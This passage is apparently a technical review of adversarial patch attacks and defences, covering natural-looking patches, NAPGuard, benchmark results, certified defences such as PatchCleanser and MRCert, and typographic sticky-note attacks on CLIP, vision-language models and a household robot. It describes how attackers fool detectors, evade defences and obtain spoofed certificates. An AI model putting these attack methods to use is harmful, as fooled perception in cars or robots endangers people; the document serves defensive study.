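That 1% limits how much of a large patch the defence can treat. Even if the window moves by only one pixel at a time, a 224 × 224 image has 30,625 window positions, and 1% of them is about 306. If those positions are adjacent, the windows together cover a square about 67 pixels wide, or 9% of the image. A patch that covers a quarter of the image could remain mostly untreated unless the chosen windows were spread out across it.

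On ImageNet, PatchBlock raised a ResNet-50's accuracy against Brown and colleagues' patch from 3.0% to 68.7%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not give the patch's size. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker may reduce the benefit, but do not report testing against one.

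## Patches that look natural or carry meaning

Many empirical defences search an image for oddities such as busy texture or sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. An attacker can respond by making the patch look ordinary. The term "semantic patch" can mean such a patch, which resembles a normal picture, such as a dog on a T-shirt, but contains details that mislead the model. It can also mean a patch whose visible content has a meaning that the model responds to, such as the word "taxi" on a note beside a clock.

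Attackers usually make natural-looking patches with an image generator. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) describes an attack that uses a generative adversarial network, which turns a list of numbers into a picture. The attack adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels, so each candidate patch still looks like something the generator learned to draw. In BadPatch, Wang and colleagues start from a picture the attacker chooses. They convert it into the half-noisy form a diffusion model would produce midway through generating an image, make limited changes to that form, and let the model finish the picture.

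A patch's content matters little to a certified defence, because the proof holds for any pixels inside the region. A sticky note 7.6 cm wide covers about 1% of a tightly cropped sign 75 cm wide, so a certificate for a 2% square holds whatever is written on the note. An empirical defence that detects patches by their unnatural texture has no such guarantee when the content changes.

### NAPGuard

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed the defence *NAPGuard* specifically for natural-looking patches. They modified the object detector YOLOv5 to detect only one class, "patch", and trained it on their own collection of 9,266 images. The collection contains 25 patches, 15 of them natural-looking.

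Their method assumes that a patch's adversarial effect lies mainly in its high frequencies, the fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. They also argue that the fine detail of natural-looking patches blends in with the surroundings. They therefore train the detector on each image x together with a sharpened copy,

S(x) = x − ∇²x,

where ∇² measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours. Sharpening makes the fine detail of the patch and the background more alike. An extra penalty pushes the network to produce similar internal features for both versions, so that it learns to recognise patches that blend in. When NAPGuard is in use, it also blurs areas with strong low-frequency content, which should suppress the natural-looking part of a patch and leave the adversarial part.

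NAPGuard found natural-looking patches with an average precision of 91.0%. The same detector with ordinary training reached about 53%, and Adversarial YOLO, retrained on the same collection, reached 30.8%. Almost all of the gain over the ordinary detector came from the training, since the blurring added only about 0.1 points. These scores measure how well NAPGuard finds patches, not how well it finds the people behind them, which is what a camera operator needs.

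### A benchmark of 94 patches

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a benchmark presented at the computer vision conference ICCV. It covers nine empirical and two certified defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors. They used 94 patches, with one per detector for each of eight attacks and six in total for the other five. They pasted each patch into 1,000 images, producing 94,000 patched images.

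Across the 11 detectors, average precision for people was 30.7% without a defence, 76.5% with NutNet, 76.1% with PAD and 75.9% with NAPGuard. NAPGuard located patches more accurately than any other defence, but it restored detections slightly less well than NutNet and PAD.

The table shows results for five attacks. GNAP uses a generative adversarial network, and DM-NAP uses a diffusion model. The last column gives the overlap between the area NAPGuard marked and the real patch, as a share of the total area covered by the two together.

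| Attack | Natural-looking | No defence | NAPGuard | NutNet | NAPGuard's overlap with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | no | 36.6% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 77.2% |
| AdvPatch | no | 33.9% | 74.4% | 72.3% | 65.2% |
| TC-EGA | no | 44.4% | 68.2% | 80.2% | 49.2% |
| GNAP | yes | 73.5% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 10.6% |
| DM-NAP | yes | 71.2% | 74.0% | 81.3% | 35.0% |

Most defences raised average precision only slightly against the two natural-looking patches, GNAP and DM-NAP, and Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that such patches are harder to defend against. Part of the explanation is that these patches are weaker attacks, which leaves less precision to recover. The detectors averaged 92.7% on clean images, and the natural-looking patches lowered this by roughly 20 points, compared with roughly 56 for T-SEA. NAPGuard recovered 8 points against GNAP, 3 against DM-NAP and 43 against T-SEA.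 Natural-looking patches do seem harder for NAPGuard to remove, but the final scores with NAPGuard are about as high as for the other patches.

### Fine detail or unfamiliar data

Zheng and colleagues tested whether natural-looking patches evade defences because of their high frequencies, which carry fine detail. They found little difference in fine detail between these patches and the others. They then calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images. A smaller distance means the sets are more alike.

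For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the distances among the three ordinary attacks were 57 to 75, while the distances from those attacks to the two natural-looking ones were 149 to 173. Zheng and colleagues conclude that natural-looking patches are difficult to defend against because of the data distribution. A defence trained on ordinary patches has had few examples like the natural-looking ones to learn from. By the same measure, the natural-looking patches were also further from clean images than the ordinary patches, so the distance seems to reflect unfamiliarity more than how natural a patch looks.

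The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* mentions an exception. The TC-EGA patch made against YOLOv2 does not look natural, but it is far from the other patches and evaded both NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO. This fits the explanation well, because the patch was still unfamiliar to the defences. The evidence is still only a correlation across a few attacks. A direct test would change a patch's fine detail while keeping it equally familiar to the defence.

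Retraining gives some further support. Zheng and colleagues retrained Segment and Complete, Adversarial YOLO and NAPGuard on their dataset and report a 15.09% improvement in average precision. This is the mean gain in percentage points across the three defences and seven attacks. The 21 individual gains range from 2.7 to 67.1 points, and the average for the two natural-looking attacks is about 8.1.

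The largest gain was against AdvCloak, a patch designed for clothing that Zheng and colleagues had kept out of the training data. Average precision with Segment and Complete rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. Without this result, the mean gain would be 12.5 points. NAPGuard improved from 71.4% to 85.7% against DM-NAP with no change to its method, although its new training data included patches from the same attack. But when Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on the APRICOT photographs, it became worse against both of the clothing attacks they had held out.

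### Adaptive attacks and other conditions

The benchmark also includes adaptive attacks. For five defences, Zheng and colleagues repeated those from the original papers. For NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO, they added the defence's output to the score used to optimise the patch, so that the patch would avoid detection. Against gradient smoothing, they rewarded smooth patches. They could not calculate gradients through PAD's segmentation model, so they required the patch to resemble its surroundings instead.

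Segment and Complete was easy to bypass, but PAD lost little performance and Jedi also held up fairly well. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result to its complex segmentation model, which makes it difficult to optimise a patch against the defence. As with SuperPure, this is a weak reason for confidence, because an attacker may find a way to overcome that difficulty.

Larger patches were easier for the defences to find, but the detectors recovered fewer of the people wearing them. The number of patches mattered less. Using three patches instead of one lowered average precision for YOLOv3 with NAPGuard from 87.4% to 83.1%.

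Zheng and colleagues' figures give little support to their claim that NAPGuard does worse against irregular shapes because it marks patches with rectangular boxes. Average precision was 78.5% for a square patch, 75.5% for a circle, 74.1% for a dog shape and 77.4% for cartoon patterns. The lowest score, 52.2%, was for AdvCloak, a rectangular patch.

NAPGuard had more trouble with small patches. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that NAPGuard's average precision for finding patches was 99.5% on INRIA, a standard set of photographs of people, but only 43% to 58% on four sets of images taken from cars. Pedestrians and the patches on them take up much less of a driving image. These patches did not look natural, so their size in the image is the more likely cause of the drop. A defence trained on everyday photographs can therefore have a lower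 size limit as well as an upper one.

### Words that models read

Written words are the clearest example of a patch whose meaning affects the model's output. They work on vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. CLIP, a widely used example, represents pictures and phrases in the same mathematical space and labels a picture with the closest phrase. A word in the picture can move the picture's representation closer to the matching phrase. *QuISE* (2026) traces the attack to a 2021 study by Goh and colleagues, who showed that a misleading written label could override the object in CLIP's classification.

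Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs for *SCAM*, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Models had to choose between the name of the object and the word. When the team covered the writing with the colour of the note, most models were almost always right. With the writing visible, accuracy across 99 models fell by an average of 26 percentage points. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the picture.

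Models that combine an image network with a large language model varied widely in how much accuracy they lost. A 13-billion-parameter version of the open model LLaVA fell from 98.9% to 58.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 99.3% to 91.1% and GPT-4o from 99.5% to 96.8%. The two that lost the least were released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be even harder to fool with a plain note.

These attacks require no copy of the model and no optimisation. A handwritten note also has no adversarial texture, so a defence that relies on detecting such texture would probably miss it.

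Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested printed words on a simulated household robot. They placed stickers naming the object the robot had to fetch. When a sticker appeared in the box around another object, CLIP could relabel that object. The robot stored the wrong label in its map of the room and kept it after the sticker left the camera's view. In some runs, the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of the 59 runs in which the team could clearly attribute a failure to the sticker.

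Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to the robot's software for this test. They explain that the original object detector does not match images with text as CLIP does, so it would not respond to the stickers. Their result therefore applies to robots built around models like CLIP. They also cite CHAI, an attack that optimises both the wording and appearance of signs and succeeded more than 87% of the time in real-world tests on robots.

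### The cost of ignoring text

One defence is to make the model ignore text, but many tasks require reading it. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, built a benchmark with questions about both the objects and the text in the same scene. They added a misleading object name for the object questions and a misleading phrase for the text questions. The table shows accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA.

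| Training | Object questions, attacked | Text questions, clean | Text questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| Extra training on attacked object questions | 98.1% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Extra training on both kinds of question | 97.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

Training on object questions alone nearly eliminated the errors that misleading words caused, but the model lost much of its ability to read. In the 13-billion-parameter version, accuracy on clean text questions fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. Training on both object and text questions avoided this loss. The test attacks came from the same process as the training attacks, so the result does not show how the model would handle a new kind of misleading text.

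Other defences need no retraining. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) identifies the parts of CLIP's image network that respond most to written words and intervenes there. It reports substantial gains on attacked images from Waseda and colleagues' benchmark. *QuISE* edits out content that is irrelevant to the question, which helps only if the misleading text is irrelevant. If someone asks what a sign says, the model has to read the whole sign, including any part that an attacker has added.

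### When the patch changes the correct answer

A certificate guarantees the answer that was correct before the attack. Let t(x, q) be the correct answer to question q about image x. For every attacked image x′, the certificate guarantees

D(x′, q) = t(x, q),

whereas the user wants D(x′, q) = t(x′, q). The two are the same only if nothing in the patch can change the correct answer.

Suppose someone sticks a "bleach" label over the word "water" on a bottle. If the question is what the object is, the answer is still "bottle", and the guarantee is what the user wants. If the question is what is written on the label, the correct answer is now "bleach", and a defence that returned "water" would be wrong. If the question is whether the contents are safe to drink, the answer depends on whether the new label is true. A true label and a false one can produce identical images, so no defence that uses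 only the image can be right in both cases.

If the word fits inside the assumed patch, each of the two bottle images is an attacked version of the other. A model that reads both labels correctly therefore cannot be certified on the reading question for either image. PatchCleanser's check would normally reject both images, because a mask that hides the word leaves nothing to read. But higher certified accuracy can mean a worse model on questions like this, because a model that guessed "water" from the bottle's shape could pass the check, and its certificate would guarantee that it ignores the label.

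Speed limit signs raise the same problem. Road workers may cover the number on a sign with a lower one, and a vandal could make the same change. The pixels can be identical even though the legal limit is different. A car could compare the sign with a map or a record of roadworks, but a defence that only processes the image cannot determine which number is valid.

Researchers avoid these cases by restricting what the attacker may change. Waseda and colleagues keep their misleading phrases away from the text that answers the question, because otherwise even a person could not answer it. *VisualJevBench* (2026), a benchmark of 800 images and 3,200 questions, includes misleading text, arrows, icons and colour patches, but only as "answer-preserving image manipulations". These rules make the scores easier to interpret, since every changed answer is clearly an error, but they also exclude attackers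 who replace the important text itself. Such a rule cannot be written as one region set for all questions, because the off-limits parts of the image depend on the question.

What people see in an image does not always determine which answer is correct. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) finds that vision-language models read only one of the texts in images with two overlaid texts, although people can read both. A model could report one message accurately and still miss the one that a person would act on.

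It can also be unclear whether a detector should report a pictured object. Zheng and colleagues tested an "appearing" attack, a patch that makes a detector report a person where there is none. These detections are clearly wrong, so a lower score is better. YOLOv2's average precision for the phantom people was 35.4% without a defence, 35.1% with Adversarial YOLO, about 1% with NAPGuard and zero with PAD or NutNet. An ordinary poster of a person has no adversarial pattern to remove, and the correct answer depends on the application. Photo-search software may be right to report the person on the poster, but a car should not brake for it.

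## What a certificate says about an image seen in use

PatchCleanser's 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet was measured on a set of clean, labelled test images. A camera operator would rather have a guarantee for the picture the camera has just taken, which has no label and may already contain a patch.

If the camera's pictures resemble the test photographs, the score estimates how often the defence will withstand the strongest attack within the patch limit, but it does not identify which pictures the defence will withstand that attack on. Xiang and colleagues write in the PatchCleanser paper, "we do not aim to guarantee robustness/correctness for individual images in the wild". Their check compares each prediction with the true label, which is not available for a new picture.

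### Checking the model against its own answer

The obvious substitute for the true label is the model's own prediction. Let u be the image that the camera delivers. PatchCleanser's two-mask check then becomes

F(u ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = F(u) for all m₀ and m₁ in M.

PatchCleanser's proof holds for any label, so if an image u passes the check, the defence returns F(u) for u and for every image that differs from u by one patch within the limit. The check does not show that F(u) is the correct label.

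*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a classifier that gives every image the same label. The paper is about noise attacks, but this classifier would also pass the two-mask check on every image. If the check also compared predictions with the true labels, the classifier's certified accuracy on ImageNet would be 0.1%, because only one image in a thousand belongs to the class it always predicts.

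### From the received image back to the clean one

Stability becomes more useful if it reveals something about the picture before the attack. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, found a simple way to make this connection. Suppose u is a clean image x with a patch in region r. The two images are identical outside r, so x is also a version of u with different content in r:

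if u is in A_R(x), then x is in A_R(u).

A certificate for u covers every image in A_R(u), including the clean image x, which the defender has never seen. The defended model therefore gives u the same label it would have given x. If it would have misclassified x, it gives u the same wrong label.

Yatsura and colleagues' defence is for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image. It makes K masked versions of the image, uses a second network to fill in the hidden parts, and takes a vote on each pixel's label. A patch can affect at most T of the versions. If all K versions agree and K is at least 2T + 1, no patch can change the result.

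For example, let K be 5 and T be 2, and suppose a pixel is labelled "road" in all five versions of a received image. If the image contains a patch, restoring the original content would change at most two votes. At least three would still be for "road", so the pixel would get the same label in the clean image.

This reasoning does not work for defences that guarantee only an alarm. Their guarantee holds only if the clean image also passes the check, and nobody can test that when only the attacked image is available. PatchCensor accepted the attacked image of the mud turtle as a terrapin, and its guarantee did not apply because the clean photograph would have set off the alarm.

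A developer may also want to know how many patched images will still qualify for a certificate. Trying a few attacks cannot establish this, because a stronger attack might leave fewer images that qualify. Yatsura and colleagues therefore propose testing clean images against two patches at once, which covers every patched version of an image and anything one further patch could turn it into. In a small demonstration with patches of 0.1% of the image, they certified the correct label for 42% of pixels on one set of everyday scenes and 28% on another.

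The same test doubles the lead that strip voting needs. With 19-pixel strips and a 32-pixel patch, for example, the required lead rises from 100 to 200 of the 224 votes.

### Why masking loses the certificate under attack

PatchCleanser can issue certificates of this kind for clean images, but Zhou and colleagues show in the MRCert paper that it cannot do so once a patch has changed the classifier's prediction.

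Suppose a clean image x passes the check with the label y, and a patch within the limit turns it into u, which the classifier labels w instead of y. Some mask m* hides the patch, so u ⊙ m* is identical to x ⊙ m* and the classifier labels it y. But the check on u requires every masked version to have the label w, so u fails. PatchCleanser still returns y because of its second round of masks, but it cannot certify the answer. Using more masks in the same check does not help, because some combination will always hide the patch.

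The result depends on comparing the masked predictions with the unmasked one. PatchCleanser never classifies the unmasked image, so its check could require only that the masked predictions agree with each other. This weaker check would help with very few attacked images, because the patch would have to stop working under every mask, including masks that leave it fully visible.

### MRCert's sequence of checks

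To certify patched images as well as clean ones, MRCert takes these steps:

1. Classify the image under every pair of masks. If all the labels match F(u), return F(u).
2. Otherwise, look for a single mask whose label stays the same under any two additional masks. If there is one, return its label.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose label stays the same under any two additional masks. If there is one, return its label.
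4. If nothing has worked, return F(u).

MRCert treats an image that stops at step 1 as free of harmful patches, one that stops at step 2 as having one patch, and one that stops at step 3 as having two or more.

MRCert uses one more mask to certify a label than to assign it. For an answer from step 1, every combination of three masks must give F(u). For an answer from step 2, the label must stay the same under any three additional masks, four in total. MRCert does not certify answers from steps 3 and 4.

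This example shows how it infers that there is one patch. A patch has fooled the classifier, which would recognise the clean image under any four masks. Step 1 fails because some masks hide the patch and restore the correct label. Step 2 succeeds with a mask that hides the patch, because the label then stays correct under any further masks.

Step 2 adds two masks at a time in case there is a second patch. Suppose an image has two patches, either of which can fool the classifier alone, and MRCert tries a mask that hides neither. One more mask would leave a patch visible, so the classifier could give the same wrong label in every test. Two more masks can hide both patches, and the label then changes.

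MRCert counts the masks needed to restore a stable label, which may differ from the number of stickers. It does not count a sticker that has no effect on the classifier. A clean speed limit sign can fail step 1 if the masks hide its digits, and MRCert may then treat it as patched.

### Why four masks are enough

The defender knows only u, so any image in A_R(u) could be the clean original. Most of these candidates still contain the attacker's patch and have a further change elsewhere. The certificate must show that MRCert gives all of them the same label.

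Let m₁ be the mask that step 2 found for u, let y be its label, and let v be any image in A_R(u). Some mask m₂ hides the region where v differs from u, so v and u are identical under m₁ and m₂ together. The certificate for u therefore ensures that v has the label y under these two masks, and also when any two others are added.

MRCert can only return y for v. Step 1 accepts a label only if it appears under every pair of masks, and the pair m₁ and m₂ gives y. Steps 2 and 3 accept a label only if it stays the same under any two additional masks, and adding m₁ and m₂ also gives y. None of these three steps can therefore accept another label. MRCert never reaches step 4, because m₁ and m₂ satisfy step 3 if steps 1 and 2 have not returned an answer.

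### Results on attacked images

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 random images from each of three datasets, with one patch per image. They ran each attack from 80 random starting points and kept the most damaging result. Their main measure, adversarial certified accuracy, is how often the defence returns the correct label with a certificate on patched images that the undefended classifier gets wrong. The table shows the results for ImageNet.

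| Measure | PatchCURE, 16 pixels | MRCert, 16 pixels | PatchCURE, 32 pixels | MRCert, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all patched images | 67.6% | 62.4% | 62.2% | 49.0% |
| Correct and certified, all patched images | 12.8% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| Adversarial certified accuracy | 0.0% | 35.1% | 0.0% | 24.8% |

PatchCURE gave more correct answers, but it could not certify any answer where the patch had fooled the undefended classifier. MRCert certified 35.1% of those cases for 16-pixel patches. An operator who needs as many correct answers as possible would do better with PatchCURE, while MRCert suits a system that can act on certified answers and treat the others more cautiously.

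The 35.1% comes from about 427 images, so the margin of error is between 4 and 5 percentage points. The attack also targeted the classifier without accounting for MRCert's recovery steps, so an attack designed to prevent certificates might prevent more of them. However, the four-mask test on clean images gives a lower bound that holds for any attack within the limit. This bound is 38.7% of all images for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel patches, compared with the 44.2% and 24.8% measured under this attack.

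These figures exclude certified wrong answers. If the patch is within the limit, MRCert can certify a wrong answer only if it would also have misclassified the clean image, as it does for 18.7% of ImageNet. For 16-pixel patches, at least 38.7% of images get a correct certified answer and at most 18.7% get a wrong one, so at least two thirds of certified answers are correct. For 32-pixel patches, that minimum is only 45%.

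The real shares are probably much higher, since a misclassified image rarely keeps the same wrong label under so many combinations of masks. VOT, the voting defence in the same comparison, could certify more wrong labels because it misclassifies 28.6% of clean images.

### How a wrong answer gets a certificate

MRCert's guarantee assumes that every image it receives is either clean or a clean image with one patch within the limit. Zhou and colleagues state this premise, which they take from Yatsura and colleagues. If the attacker exceeds the limit, the clean image x is not in A_R(u), and a certificate for the received image u implies nothing about x.

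The certificate can still be valid in a narrow sense, because it guarantees that adding a small patch to u will not change the label, even if the label is already wrong.

Suppose a defence allows for one patch and an attacker puts several stickers on a stop sign, too far apart for one mask to hide two of them. Any visible sticker makes the classifier output "speed limit". Without stickers, the classifier would recognise the sign under any four masks. The table shows what each defence would return.

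| Stickers | PatchCleanser, checked against its own prediction | MRCert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct, not certified | correct, certified |
| 2 | wrong, not certified | correct, not certified |
| 3 | wrong, certified | wrong, not certified |
| 4 | wrong, certified | wrong, certified |

With three stickers, two masks always leave at least one visible, so all of PatchCleanser's predictions agree on "speed limit". To certify an image, MRCert tests three masks together. One combination hides all three stickers and changes the prediction back to "stop sign", so MRCert does not certify "speed limit". With four stickers, three masks always leave at least one visible, and MRCert wrongly certifies "speed limit".

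A spread-out pattern that still works when partly hidden has the same effect. On ImageNet, DorPatch used such a pattern to obtain certified wrong answers for half of the images, even with its smallest budget. Agreement under masking is therefore good evidence that an image contains no patch that one mask can hide, but the predictions may also agree because a larger attack survives the masking.

Researchers had already found this problem in defences against noise. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) changed images by more than the assumed budget but kept the changes smooth, so that people would hardly notice them. The defence tests whether a label survives added random noise, so they optimised each image to keep its wrong label under that noise. They call the resulting certificates "spoofed".

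The strength of these certificates did not reveal the attack. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had stronger certificates on average than natural ones at every noise level tested. On ImageNet, this was true only at the lowest of three noise levels, and by a very small margin.

### Treating disagreement as an alarm

Cullen and colleagues argue that only the absence of a certificate is currently reliable information. This goes too far if something physical enforces the patch limit, because the argument by Yatsura and colleagues then links the answer to the clean image. It also overstates how informative a missing certificate is. By MRCert's figures, at least 23% of clean ImageNet photographs would have no certificate for 16-pixel patches, and at least 42% would have none for 32-pixel patches.

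Raising an alarm for every missing certificate might be acceptable if a person reviews the pictures later, but the alarms would be far too frequent for a car. In *CrossCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe a version of PatchCleanser that raises a warning only if the second round of masks also fails to settle the disagreement. In that case, the original PatchCleanser would return the majority label without a warning. After a warning, the system could discard the picture or pass it to a fallback.

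An attacker may set off such an alarm on purpose, so CrossCert also offers "unwavering certification", which guarantees that no patch within the limit can change the label or trigger a warning. CrossCert runs two different defences and compares their worst cases. In its best setting, it could give this guarantee for 44.7% of ImageNet images.

MRCert's steps could provide a useful intermediate signal. An answer from step 2 gives the system a usable label and a hint that something in the picture was misleading the classifier. The operator of a car fleet could record these cases and send someone to inspect a sign that keeps producing them.

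Operators should count false alarms as errors when they report performance on clean images. In their survey, Xiang and colleagues criticise the reported results of several alarm-based defences for omitting false alarms. One of these defences, by Yatsura and colleagues, raised false alarms on about 20% of correctly labelled pixels.

An alarm triggered by disagreement between predictions cannot detect an attack that makes every prediction agree, so the operator still needs to know which attacks the masks were designed for.

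### How to report a patch limit

Someone choosing a defence needs more than a single certified accuracy for a square patch covering 2% of the image. The PatchCleanser paper is more useful because it also reports results for a range of sizes, for all upright rectangles covering up to 1% of the image, and for two patches. An operator could produce the same kinds of results with images from its own cameras, and should report them separately for the objects that matter most, because PatchCleanser's certified accuracy ranges from 4% to 100% across ImageNet's classes.

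Two more figures would help with certificates issued in use. The result of the two-patch test on clean images shows how many patched images are sure to receive a certificate with the correct label. The share of certified answers that are wrong shows how far a user can rely on a certificate. Operators should also measure this share for attacks beyond the limit, where the proof offers no protection.

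Each certificate should also state its condition. For the usual limit, the wording could be: "If an attacker altered at most one square of up to 32 × 32 pixels in this 224 × 224 image, the system would have given the unaltered image the same label." This does not guarantee that the label is correct. For a tightly cropped sign 75 cm wide, the operator could add that the square corresponds to a sticker about 11 cm wide, so that a road crew can check the condition with a tape measure.

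One reason to keep individual certificates private is that they can help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and Montague, 2023) describes an attack that used a model's certificates to guide its search and found the smallest harmful change 74% more often than comparable attacks. Those certificates give the amount of noise an image can withstand, which is more information than a yes or no for a patch. But even with a yes or no, an attacker could test which oversized patches receive a certificate. Operators could publish the limits and overall scores, and show the certificates for individual images only to people they trust.

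Processing time is another obstacle to using certificates on the road. MRCert needs about 2.4 seconds per image, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 33 metres in that time.
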